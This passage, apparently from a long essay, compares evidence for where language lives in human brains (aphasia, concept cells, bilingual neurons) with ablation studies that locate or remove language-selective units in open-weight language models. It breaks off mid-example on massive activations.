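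Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, used brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes in their native English, Chinese or French. The researchers ran the same text through a language model and fitted a formula that predicts activity at each point in the brain from the model's internal activity. They then tested the formula on parts of the recording they had not used for fitting. If damaging some of the model's weights makes the predictions worse, those weights had been contributing something that also shows up in the brain.

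They did this with six models. In each, they estimated which weights mattered for all three languages and which mattered especially for one, then set the top 1 per cent of each group to zero. Removing the shared weights cut the correlation between predicted and measured brain activity by about 60 per cent. Removing the weights for one language had a much smaller effect, which was largest for native speakers of that language. Removing the French weights also affected predictions for English speakers more than for Chinese speakers, and removing the English weights affected predictions for French speakers more than for Chinese speakers.

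The 60 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because general damage to the models could explain it. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, removing the shared weights raised the perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The model has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, and giving them all equal probability would produce a perplexity of only about 150,000. The damaged model therefore did far worse than random guessing, and it would be surprising if its activity still predicted brain activity well. Cui and colleagues also tried removing weights at random, but they concede that this comparison does not fully rule out general damage.

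The smaller effects are more informative because the models still worked. They suggest that brain activity carries some information specific to the language a person is hearing. But all the lesions were in the models, so they can't show which brain tissue people need for language. Each listener also heard only one language, so the study compares people who heard English with people who heard French or Chinese, and doesn't show how two languages share the brain of someone who speaks both.

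### What people lose and what they keep

Strokes provide the main evidence that adults need the language network. Fedorenko and colleagues report that damage to the frontal and temporal areas containing this network causes aphasia, but that people usually recover fairly quickly if the damage is small. Lasting aphasia typically requires extensive damage to several parts of the network and the fibres between them. The rear temporal part seems to be the most necessary. The network as a whole therefore matters more than most of its parts, as one would expect if the parts all do similar work.

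*Remapping and Reconnecting the Language Network after Stroke* points out that nearly every language task activates the same areas, yet damage to different areas causes very different problems. Fedorenko and colleagues would attribute many of these differences to damage outside the language network. Which areas a stroke damages depends on the blood supply, not the network's borders, so it may also affect nearby areas that plan speech or recognise sounds. Few patients had a scan that located their language areas before the stroke, so it is often impossible to tell which areas they lost.

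People with global aphasia, the most severe kind, can barely speak or understand language, but many of them can still think well. Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia in 2005. The men had trouble telling "The lion killed the man" from "The man killed the lion", because they could no longer use word order to tell who did what. Yet they could distinguish 59 − 13 from 13 − 59, and solve sums in which they had to calculate the part in brackets first. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, other people with aphasia can still solve logic problems, enjoy music and work out what someone else believes.

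Patients with severe aphasia also show that a brain region can be active during a task that doesn't require it. When healthy people judge the meaning of pictures, their language networks respond somewhat, and the response carries information about the pictures. But patients with severe aphasia do as well as anyone else on the same task.

Losing brain tissue very early in life can affect language much less than losing it in adulthood. A woman known as EG lacks most of her left temporal lobe, probably since birth. Wang, Tuckute and colleagues (2026) report in *The cerebellum specializes for language* that her language is intact and her language network is in her right hemisphere. They also studied a 14-year-old girl, C1, who was born without a left hemisphere and has no problems with language or thinking. An adult who lost the same tissue in a stroke would probably have severe and lasting aphasia.

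So a person can know English without a left temporal lobe, although most English speakers need theirs. Whether someone needs a piece of tissue depends on their particular brain and its history. In Kenny's terms, EG and her neighbours have the same ability, but its vehicle is in a different place in her brain. This change of place may cause problems for some children, however. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* notes that most children with early damage learn to converse normally, but often later than others, and that careful tests sometimes reveal lasting difficulties with more complex language.

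Language can move to the other side of the brain, but it seems to end up in particular places there. EG's language network looks roughly like a mirror image of the usual one, and the reversal extends to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that also has areas responding to language. These responses are usually stronger on the right, because each side of the cerebellum connects mainly with the opposite side of the cortex. In EG they were stronger on the left, and more so than in 73 of 74 other adults. Her right cerebellum nevertheless had an area that responded selectively to language, although the left side of her cortex had no language responses to pass on to it.

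### Shallow and deep understanding

If people with global aphasia can still reason, they must still know most of what they knew about lions before they lost the word "lion". In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) propose that the language network achieves only a *shallow* understanding of a sentence. It recognises the words, works out how they fit together and builds a rough representation of what the sentence means, using only patterns in how people use words. This representation stays much the same if someone rephrases or translates the sentence.

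*Deep* understanding means building a model of the situation that the sentence describes and connecting it with what one knows and has experienced. Casto and colleagues think this requires the network to pass information to other areas, which they call exportation. One of their examples is the sentence "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another." A reader with a shallow understanding can say who moved what, while one with a deep understanding may also wonder whether the man scraped the glue off with a knife or pressed the two pieces together.

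The clearest evidence for exportation concerns thoughts about other people's minds. An area above and behind the right ear, along with a few others, responds strongly when people read what a character in a story believes, but much less when they have to draw a similar inference about a physical object, such as a photograph. It also responds to silent films in which viewers have to work out what someone is thinking, so it isn't specifically for language. The evidence is thinner for physical events and places. One study found that people could understand descriptions of motion without any activity in the areas that respond to seeing things move. Casto and colleagues cite this study and present exportation as a hypothesis to test.

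Their evidence that the network is shallow comes partly from patients with aphasia and partly from responses to nonsense sentences. The network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Chomsky's famous example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense, as to "Sally went to the park to walk her dog". They infer that knowledge of the world does not constrain how the network processes a sentence. This inference is a bit hasty, because two sentences can cause equally strong activity in different patterns, and one of those patterns might reflect the fact that ideas have no colour. The patients who lose language but keep their knowledge of the world are better evidence, because they show that this knowledge must have a basis elsewhere too.

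Casto and colleagues write that the language network doesn't really understand things and "only knows how people talk about them". Bennett and Hacker would object that only the person knows anything. In their terms, the claim would be that a person who had only this network to rely on would know how people talk about glue but very little about glue itself. Searle described the Chinese system in almost the same way. If Casto and colleagues are right, the Churchlands could have made their point with the whole language network instead of a neuron, because the network does not understand English in the deep sense but people do.

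Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2024 between two kinds of linguistic competence. *Formal* competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as that "the keys to the cabinet are" is right and "the keys to the cabinet is" is wrong. *Functional* competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which may also take reasoning, knowledge of facts and a sense of what the other person wants. Someone who gives bad directions to the station in perfect English has formal competence but falls short in functional competence.

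People with global aphasia have lost most of their formal competence but kept many abilities that functional competence draws on. They can't use those abilities to complain at the post office, because they can't produce or follow the sentences. This pattern of loss makes the language network, wherever it lies in a given brain, a good candidate for the part that carries formal competence. No similarly compact part carries functional competence, since almost anything a person knows can help in a conversation.

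None of this shows that the language network is enough on its own for even formal competence. Nobody can test that by moving the network into another head. Wilder Penfield, the surgeon who made brain stimulation during surgery famous, could stop patients from speaking or make them cry out a vowel by applying current to the cortex, but he never made a patient say a word.

### Cells that respond to one person

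Recordings from single human neurons are rare because they require electrodes inside the brain. Researchers can make them when patients need electrodes or brain surgery for medical reasons. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from eight people with epilepsy whose doctors were trying to find where their seizures began. They recorded from 993 single neurons or small clusters of neurons in and around the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is important for memory. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, place or thing.

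One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry (including some in costume as Catwoman), a drawing of her, and her written name. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. Rey and Gori found in six patients that most neurons in this region respond to people's identity in a nearly binary way. They either respond to a person or don't, and the response doesn't indicate which picture of that person the patient saw.

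This neuron can hardly be the only one that responds to Halle Berry. With a few dozen electrodes in a brain of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, the researchers would have been very unlikely to find the only neuron for any particular actress. In 2006, members of the same group estimated that as many as two million of the roughly one billion neurons in the region might respond to a given person or object. Each of those neurons probably also responds to other things that the researchers didn't show.

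The recordings show that a concept cell carries information about a person, and that both a face and a printed name can activate it. They don't show that making the cell fire would be enough to bring Halle Berry to mind. People can speak English without these cells. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain. Afterward Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories, but he still talked with researchers in English over the next five decades.

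### Cells that respond to kinds of words

In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) recorded from 287 neurons in the left frontal lobes of 13 people who were awake during brain surgery. The area contains parts of the language network and of other networks. Each patient heard about 130 sentences, and the researchers sorted the words into nine groups, such as food, animals, actions and names.

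Forty-eight of the neurons, about 17 per cent, responded differently to words from one or sometimes two of the groups. For example, one might respond more to words for food. The preference was usually moderate. On a scale where 0 means the same response to every group and 1 means a response to only one, the selective neurons averaged 0.32 in one set of recordings and 0.42 in another.

The researchers then trained a program to guess a word's group from the activity of the 48 selective neurons. It was right 36 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing among the nine groups. Together, the neurons carried information about meaning, but not enough to identify a word's group most of the time.

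The responses also depended on the sentence. When seven of the patients heard the same words in a jumbled order ("to pirate with in bike took is one"), selectivity among the selective neurons in one set of recordings fell from 0.34 to 0.19. Neurons responded more differently to "sun" and "son", which sound the same, than to words such as "son" and "dad", which sound different but belong to the same group. A neuron that only detected a certain sound would have done the opposite. The cells' activity is therefore related to what a word means in its sentence.

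This doesn't mean that anyone needs these 48 neurons for language. Jamali and colleagues recorded from the middle frontal gyrus, in the frontal lobe. According to the consensus recommendations for surgeons, removing tissue there is likely to cause only temporary language problems, so a patient who lost all 48 neurons might soon talk normally again.

### Two languages in the same neurons

Jamali and colleagues recorded only from native English speakers and left bilingual people for later work. *Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* reports recordings from the hippocampus of people equally fluent in English and Spanish. The recordings covered hundreds of neurons in four patients with epilepsy, according to Rice University's *How do bilingual brains navigate between languages?* The patients listened to stories, read phrases aloud and conversed in both languages.

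Some neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "earth" and "tierra". The researchers call them putative translation neurons. Most neurons responded differently to words in the two languages. However, the similarities between the responses to different words were the same in both languages. If "dog" and "cat" produced similar patterns of activity across the neurons and "table" a very different one, the same was true of "perro", "gato" and "mesa".

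Two imaginary neurons are enough to show how this can happen. The numbers are how many times each one fires in a second.

| English | Neuron A | Neuron B | Spanish | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 6 | 2 | perro | 2 | 6 |
| cat | 5 | 3 | gato | 3 | 5 |
| table | 1 | 7 | mesa | 7 | 1 |

Neuron A fires most for "dog" in English and for "mesa" ("table") in Spanish, so a recording from A alone would suggest that it responds to different meanings in the two languages. But if we plot the two neurons' firing rates for each word as a point on a graph, "dog" and "cat" are √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, apart, and so are "perro" and "gato". "Dog" and "table" are √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, apart, as are "perro" and "mesa". The words therefore have the same geometry in both languages, even though neither neuron responds to the two languages in the same way.

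To respond to animals in both languages, a third neuron would have to depend on A in English and on B in Spanish. Similarly, the real study found that the shared geometry lay along different directions in the two languages. The researchers suggest this may help keep the languages from interfering with each other. The table also shows why scans can't settle how bilingual people store their languages. The two neurons together fire eight times a second for each of the six words, so an instrument that measured only their total activity would find no difference between dogs and tables, or between English and Spanish.

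Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* quotes the lead author, Xinyuan Yan, as calling bilingual meaning "an emergent property of neural populations". That is a fair description of the geometry, because the distance between two patterns is a property of a group of neurons, not of any single neuron. The article also says the brain doesn't appear to rely on one-to-one translation cells. But the study found candidates for such cells, and recording from them can't show how much the patients rely on them. The study also had only four patients, and Molaison's case suggests that people don't need the hippocampus to speak either language.

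In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) think that the brain uses distributed representations for language in general, in which each neuron responds to a mixture of sounds, grammar and meaning, and changes its response with the context. They expect the same neurons to respond to both grammar and vocabulary, which fits researchers' failure to find separate areas for the two in brain scans. Part of their evidence is that the internal activity of language models can be used to predict the patterns that electrodes record in people's language areas, though they point out that this doesn't show that the brain works in the same way as the models.

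The neurons that Jamali and colleagues studied could count for or against this account, depending on how one describes them. Most of the selective neurons responded to a single group of words, which suggests specialisation. But more than 80 per cent of all the neurons weren't selective for any group, and the selective ones had only moderate preferences. A code in which each neuron contributes a little to many meanings would produce similar results, especially if the researchers sorted the words into only nine groups and looked for neurons that best fitted one of them.

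Nastase and colleagues acknowledge that concept cells are harder to reconcile with a population code, as are highly selective losses after brain damage. They suggest that the code may be sparse, with few neurons active for any one item, and that neurons with similar preferences may lie near one another. A neuron could then respond to very few things and still be one of two million that respond to Halle Berry, and a small injury could destroy many neurons with similar preferences. This would make a population code compatible with both findings, but it also makes the account harder to test, because a code that can be broad or sparse, and scattered or clustered, rules out little beyond a single cell that represents an item by itself.

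## Can English be located inside a large language model?

Researchers can record the activity of every unit in a language model, and can switch any unit off and back on, which nobody can do with a human brain. This requires the model's weights, so they mostly study open-weight models, whose developers have published them. Most of the models in these studies are small, and the largest has 72 billion weights. The findings may not hold for the strongest commercial models, whose weights are not available to outsiders.

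Most searches for English or any other language look at the units in the feed-forward part of each layer. (The layer's other part, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens.) Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has about 2.29 million of these units.

### Units that respond to one language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a method that many later studies use or criticise. They gave Llama-2 text in seven languages and counted how often each unit's activity rose above zero in each language. Dividing each rate by the sum of all seven gives that language's share of the unit's activity, *p<sub>k</sub>*. The entropy of the shares then measures how even they are:

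$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

A unit that is active equally often in all seven languages has an entropy of ln 7, or about 1.95, the highest possible. If a unit is active on 60 per cent of French tokens and 5 per cent of tokens in each of the other six languages, French has a share of two thirds, the others have 1/18 each, and the entropy is about 1.23. Tang and colleagues kept the 1 per cent of units with the lowest entropy, leaving out any that were rarely active in any language.

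In Llama-2 70B, this method identified about 23,000 units, mostly near the model's input and output. The second layer had about 7,000, while layers 5 to 47 had only about 100 each. Switching off the units for one language mainly harmed the model's predictions in that language. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to questions in Chinese at 4.30 out of 10 with all units on, 4.18 with random units off, and 2.46 with the Chinese units off. Switching off the Chinese units also lowered the grade for Japanese answers, from 2.86 to 2.31. About a quarter of the units for Chinese and Japanese were the same.

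Tang and colleagues found 836 units for English, far fewer than the about 5,000 to 6,000 they found for each of the other languages. They guessed that English needs fewer units of its own because it dominates the model's training data.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) suggests another explanation, that counting misses most of the English units. In Llama models, the function *f* lets small negative values through instead of turning them into zero. A unit can therefore have one typical value for English and another for every other language without ever rising above zero. When the researchers compared the full range of each unit's activity across languages, 63 to 72 per cent of the units they found for English averaged below zero on English text.

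They then tested both sets of English units in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing each unit's activity with its average for the other languages. This caused no measurable damage when applied to the units that Tang and colleagues' method picks out, but applying it to the new set raised the loss on English by 1.47 nats on Wikipedia articles and 1.87 nats on a second collection of texts. Moving randomly chosen units equally far from their normal activity had about 1 per cent of the effect, averaged over the seven languages.

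The same study found almost no units for Chinese alone. About 93 per cent of the units for Chinese also served at least one other language, most often just Japanese. Changing the 232 units that served only those two languages raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese Wikipedia articles and 0.92 on Japanese ones.

### Being active and making a difference

A unit's activity can carry information about which language a model is reading even if the model doesn't need that unit. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) therefore chose units by how much they contribute to the output. They took the score the model gave its answer and divided it among the units that had helped to produce it, working backwards layer by layer. They selected units whose contributions were unusually concentrated in one language, with a few very large values among many small ones.

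The researchers tested these units by switching them off in Llama-2 7B and giving the model multiple-choice exams in English, Vietnamese and Chinese. They scored the effect from 0 to 1, with a high score meaning that the model did much worse in the chosen language but only a little worse in the others.

| Units switched off | English | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by how often they are active (Tang and colleagues' method) | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
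| Chosen by contribution to the output (Le and Li's method) | 0.333 | 0.475 | 0.078 |
| Chosen at random | 0.127 | 0.060 | 0.153 |

Choosing units by their contribution worked better than counting for all three languages, but for Chinese it did worse than choosing at random. Switching off the English units lowered the model's accuracy by 11 percentage points in English, but also by 9 in Vietnamese. Le and Li found units that the model needs, but many of them are needed for more than one language.

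The two methods disagree partly because a unit can count as active without being needed. Each unit calculates two numbers from its inputs and passes on their product. Tang and colleagues' count depends only on the sign of the first number, so a unit can count as active but pass on almost nothing if the second number is close to zero. Even a unit that passes on a lot may not be needed, because other units may do the same job.

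The tests also differ. Tang and colleagues mostly measured how well a model predicts text in a language, while Le and Li used an exam with four choices per question, which takes very little writing. But that can't be the whole explanation, since Le and Li also had the model write answers, and removing the units chosen by counting did little harm to those answers. However, their model was a tenth the size of Llama-2 70B, and its Chinese answers averaged only 2.4 out of 10 before any units were removed, so they had little room to get worse.

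### Removing Chinese from Mistral-7B

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, measured the product that each unit passes on, ignoring its sign, which avoids both problems with counting. They studied three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, with 939,008 units between them. For each unit they calculated *M<sub>d</sub>*, its average activity on text of kind *d*, for English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The unit's selectivity for one kind of text is that kind's share of the total:

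$$s_d = \frac{M_d}{M_{\text{English}} + M_{\text{Spanish}} + M_{\text{Chinese}} + M_{\text{code}}}$$

A unit with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each kind. If a unit averages 1.2 on Chinese, 0.2 on Spanish and 0.1 on each of the other two, its share for Chinese is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. In each model, between 0.65 and 1.14 per cent of the units had a share above 0.6 for one of the four kinds.

Armstrong and colleagues then ranked the units by their share for each kind of text and set the output of the top 2 per cent to zero. They left out the 0.1 per cent of units that were most active overall, because removing those damages the model's performance on every kind of text. They also removed the same number of randomly chosen units and subtracted the effect.

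The largest effect was for Chinese in Mistral-7B. Removing the model's 9,175 most Chinese-selective units raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats and the loss on English by 0.013. These increases divide the typical probability of the right token by about 5,300 in Chinese and about 1.01 in English. Removing a quarter as many units raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats.

The other kinds of text showed a similar but weaker pattern. The average damage to the targeted kind was 1.82 nats in the smallest model, 2.19 in the middle one and 3.37 in the largest, while the untargeted kinds hardly changed. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that larger models depend more on such units. But the three models come from different developers, so something other than size may explain the difference.

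Most of the units that Armstrong and colleagues removed had only a moderate preference for one kind of text. In Mistral-7B, the four groups they removed in turn add up to about 8 per cent of all units, but 0.84 per cent of all units had a share above 0.6 for any kind of text. So roughly nine in ten of the removed units had a share below 0.6.

Armstrong and colleagues found nothing comparable for academic subjects when they applied the same method to exam questions, sorted into quantitative subjects, biomedical subjects, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 units had a share above 0.6 for any of these groups, and removing the top 2 per cent of units for one group often harmed performance on the others too. Yet a simple classifier could identify the subject of a question from the model's activity more than 85 per cent of the time, so the activity carries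 information about the subject even though no units specialise in it.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the tokens in the training data. Chinese and English texts consist mostly of different tokens, so training on one adjusts many weights that the other rarely uses. Biology and physics questions are both in English and share most of their words. If this explanation is right, languages that look alike should be harder to separate. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in *Language Arithmetics* when they applied Tang and colleagues' method to 21 languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 units, about three quarters of each language's total. Languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Hindi and Tibetan, had more units of their own and shared few with Latin-script languages.

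In the three models, the units selective for Spanish and Chinese were mostly in the final layers, while those for English and code were spread more evenly. Within the layers, selective units were mixed in with others, and every block of 128 neighbouring units contained at least one. This mixing matters less than it would in a brain, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. If you swap two units along with their weights, the model works exactly as before. So "where Chinese is" in a model can mean which layers it is in or a list of units, which needn't be neighbours.

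### English and Chinese in seventeen models

Removing Chinese without harming English is only half of a double dissociation. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for both halves in 17 open-weight models with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. To estimate how much a model depends on each unit, they multiplied the unit's activity by how steeply the loss changes with that activity. Then they removed the top-ranked units for one language and measured the loss on both languages.

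Removing the Chinese units harmed Chinese more than English in all 17 models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it raised the loss on one Chinese sentence by 10.7 nats and on an English sentence by 0.5. But removing the English units harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five models, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the English units harmed Chinese more than English, by 4.2 nats, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out there being no difference.

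Chinese may simply be more fragile in many of these models. Wu and colleagues also ran a weaker test, checking whether removing the Chinese units harms Chinese more, relative to English, than removing the English units does. All 17 models passed. But a model can pass even if both removals harm Chinese more than English, as seems to happen in Llama 3.1 70B, so this test can't replace a double dissociation.

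The result also depended on how the researchers ranked the units. When they ranked them by how much more active they were in one language than in the other, English had a significant effect in seven of the nine models tested this way. Chinese also had a significant effect in seven of the nine, although it had succeeded in every model under the first method. Wu and colleagues conclude only that some language-specific structure can be located in most models. They tested just 12 sentences in each language, so too little data may explain some of the failures for English.

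These results conflict less with those of Armstrong and colleagues than they seem to. Armstrong and colleagues also ranked units by activity, the method that worked better for Wu and colleagues in finding English. As Armstrong and colleagues removed units, the damage grew more slowly for English than for any other kind of text in all three of their models. They take this as a sign that English is spread throughout the network. Chinese was therefore easier to locate than English in both studies.

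This may be due more to English's share of the training data than to English itself. English makes up almost 90 per cent of the data for Llama-2, so a unit that helps with text of any kind will have learned to do so mostly on English. Removing that unit would harm both English and Chinese, so it would not count as selective for either. Models trained mostly on Chinese would be a good test of this explanation, because English should be easier to remove from them than Chinese.

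### Understanding a language or producing its words?

A high loss on Chinese text doesn't show that a model has stopped understanding Chinese. A model that still understood every word would also have a high loss if it could no longer assign much probability to Chinese tokens.

Tang and colleagues switched off the Chinese units in Llama-2 70B and asked it, in Chinese, to imagine standing on the summit of Everest and describe its feelings and the view. It answered in a jumble of Chinese and English, with "my" and "ma" inside the Chinese name for Everest. But it still described someone excited to be on the summit, so it had evidently processed the question well enough to give a relevant answer.

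The jumble also suggests that some of these units have more to do with how Chinese is written than with the language itself. The question was in the Simplified characters used in mainland China, but the Chinese parts of the damaged model's answer were in Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and write the same language. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) cites earlier studies as a warning against assuming that such units represent a language in the abstract.

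Gurgurov and colleagues put simple questions to Llama 3.1 8B while switching off the units for the language of the question and boosting those for another. The model answered in the intended language up to 55 per cent of the time, depending on how many units they changed. When they asked it in German how it was today, with its German units switched off, it still gave a sensible answer, replying in Japanese that it was well.

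Armstrong and colleagues' results for mathematics support the same conclusion. The researchers gave their three models 150 school-level word problems in English. Mistral-7B solved 32 per cent of them with its English units removed, compared with 34 per cent with random units removed. Qwen2.5-1.5B also did no worse than with random units removed, but Llama-3.2-3B fell from 29 to 16 per cent. Removing the units for computer code did more harm in all three models. So two of the models could read and solve problems in English without the units most selective for English. However, the researchers had identified those units using Wikipedia articles, so some of them may be specific to encyclopaedic style.

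A reading test measures understanding more directly. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* used multiple-choice questions about short passages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 47 per cent, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. Changing the activity of the units specific to the passage's language lowered the score by about 5 points on average, or 22 per cent of the model's margin over guessing. These units therefore contribute to understanding, at least as this test measures it, but the model kept most of its performance without their normal activity.

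If much of the understanding happens in the rest of the network, one would expect different languages to use the same parts of it. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for signs of this in Llama-2. A model normally turns its internal activity into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer, but they did so after every layer, using a technique called the logit lens. One of their prompts asked for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English word "flower" had any noticeable probability. Then "flower" became likely, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last few layers.

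Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work with concepts, rather than translating everything into English and processing it in that language. On their account, the patterns for these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. The logit lens can't easily distinguish the two explanations because it converts every pattern into tokens from the model's vocabulary. A pattern that stood for flowers in no particular language would still come out as a word in some language.

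In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a method related to sparse autoencoders to find features shared across languages in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including some for smallness and some for opposites, while features specific to each language helped to produce the answer in that language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language.

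Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment on individual units in Llama 3.1 8B, using six words in nine languages. They found hundreds of units that distinguished one of the languages from the others, many of them in the final layers. Tens of units in the early and middle layers distinguished a concept such as "cold" or a scale such as temperature. An automatic description of one of these includes both the German "kalter" and the Spanish "fria", which mean "cold".

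A search for a single unit that controlled the model's output language found none. Single units can still have a large effect. In another experiment by the same researchers, changing the activity of one unit was enough to make the model answer with the name of a state instead of its capital in most cases. The search covered only 54 prompts and one model, so it can't rule out a unit that controls language elsewhere.

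Small groups of units can control a model's output language, but different groups work for switching into and out of English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* divided the English units of Llama 3.1 8B into those with positive and those with negative average activity on English text. Adjusting 68 positive units, along with the units for the original language, switched the output into English 96 per cent of the time. Adjusting the positive units switched it out of English only 15 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for 68 of the negative units. Units are also not the only way to control the output language. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) reports controlling the output of Llama-2 7B slightly better through a few dimensions of the model's internal activity than through the units that Tang and colleagues' method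 selects.

So the language-selective units seem to matter more for recognising and producing a language's words than for working out what a text means. This doesn't show that the shared features in the middle layers amount to understanding. In their work on the brain, Casto and colleagues count a representation that stays the same under translation as part of *shallow* understanding. A feature that responds to "kalter" and "fria" could belong to a model that has learned only how people talk about cold things.

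### A language network in models

All these searches compare one language with others, whereas researchers find the human language network by comparing responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 18 language models. They selected the units that responded most strongly to sentences compared with made-up words, and called them the model's language network. Removing these units severely damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while removing the same number of random units did not. Activity in the selected units also predicted recordings from people's language areas better than activity in random units did. Using similar methods, the researchers found networks for reasoning and for thinking about other minds in only some of the models.

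Michael Hanna and colleagues (2025) objected that the selected units may be outliers, a few units with extremely high activity on almost any text. Removing outliers can ruin a model's performance on everything, so the damage would not show that the selected units specialise in language. Comparing them with random units doesn't answer this objection, because if a model had three outliers, a random 1 per cent of its units would include at least one of them only about 3 per cent of the time. It would be better to compare them with units that are just as active but don't prefer sentences. Armstrong and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding the most active units before they started.

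Hanna and colleagues looked for the circuits behind ten tasks in five models. Some tasks tested formal competence, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and others functional competence, such as recalling facts or reasoning. The circuits for formal tasks had little in common with those for functional tasks, as one would expect if models had a separate language network. But the circuits for different formal tasks also had little in common with one another. One sign of a connection between them was that a circuit for one formal task tended to do better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. In the human language network, by contrast, the same areas respond to both grammar and vocabulary.

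Particular features of grammar may be easier to locate in a model than a whole language. In December 2025, Daria Kryvosheieva and colleagues reported which units in seven open-weight models respond most to each of 67 features of English grammar. Removing these units made the models worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The units for different kinds of agreement overlapped in English, Russian and Chinese. In English, for example, some of the units that respond to the agreement between "the parents" and "are" also respond to the agreement between "these" and "books". Across 57 languages, those with more similar structures shared more of their units for subject-verb agreement.

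To write correct English, a model needs units that handle grammatical agreement, but many of these may be units it also uses for Russian. Searches that compare English with other languages will miss such shared units, because they pick out only what distinguishes English. Removing every unit used only for English might therefore leave much of the model's English grammar intact. Removing the grammar as well would probably damage other languages too.

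## What does removing parts show about where an ability is?

Some units matter to a language model whatever language it is using, and removing a handful of them can leave it unable to write anything. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for small sets of such units in 21 open-weight models. They added random noise to a model's input and ranked the units by how much their activity changed. Then they switched off one more unit at a time, starting from the top of the ranking, until the model's perplexity rose at least tenfold. Three units were enough in six of the models, including one with 72 billion weights, and the largest set had 45.

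One of the six models is a 70-billion-weight version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. When Qin and colleagues asked it for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one of the three units turned off and 0.46 with two off, and "Paris" was still its first choice. With all three off, the probability fell to 0.000005, and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked above "Paris".

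These three units are not where the model stores the capital of France. With all three off, it also answered with a row of backslashes when asked who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* or what 2 + 2 is. This model and two others of about the same size scored zero on all seven of the researchers' tests, which included science, programming and mathematics. The units are not specific to English either, since the researchers found the same three using input in English, French, German, Chinese or Spanish. Someone who had tested the model only in English could have reported finding three units that it needs for English, which would have been true but misleading, because the model needs the same units for other languages and tasks.

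Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found something similar in LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that describes pictures. Switching off the same five units stopped it from describing any of ten kinds of object, including dogs and cups. A second model, InstructBLIP, broke down only after losing between 1,200 and 10,600 units, so not every model depends this heavily on a few units.

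Even in a model with a critical set of units, turning off just one of them may hardly matter. Llama-3.2-1B has a critical set of four units and normally a perplexity of 17.9. Its perplexity is at most 18.5 with any one of the four off, and at most 24.9 with any three off. With all four off, it is about 1.6 million, far worse than guessing at random among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. An experimenter who removed units one at a time would probably have overlooked all four.

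### What the critical units may be doing

Mengxia Yu and colleagues had already found single weights whose removal badly damages a model, and called them super weights. Like most of the critical units, super weights are where the feed-forward part of a layer writes its results into the list of numbers that the model passes to later layers. They may matter because they help produce massive activations.

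Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe massive activations as extreme values in a few of those numbers, often several orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They appear for only a few tokens, mostly the first token of a text and punctuation marks. In the seven models they checked, more than 98 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, so the token's meaning hardly matters. One or two early steps create these values, and steps near the end cancel them. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces them to a few "super neurons", units that respond strongly to the first token.

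The extreme values matter because of what the model does next. Before each step, it rescales a token's numbers so that their squares average 1. Suppose that one token has the numbers (1000, 2, −1, 3) and another has (1000, −4, 2, 1). After rescaling, they become

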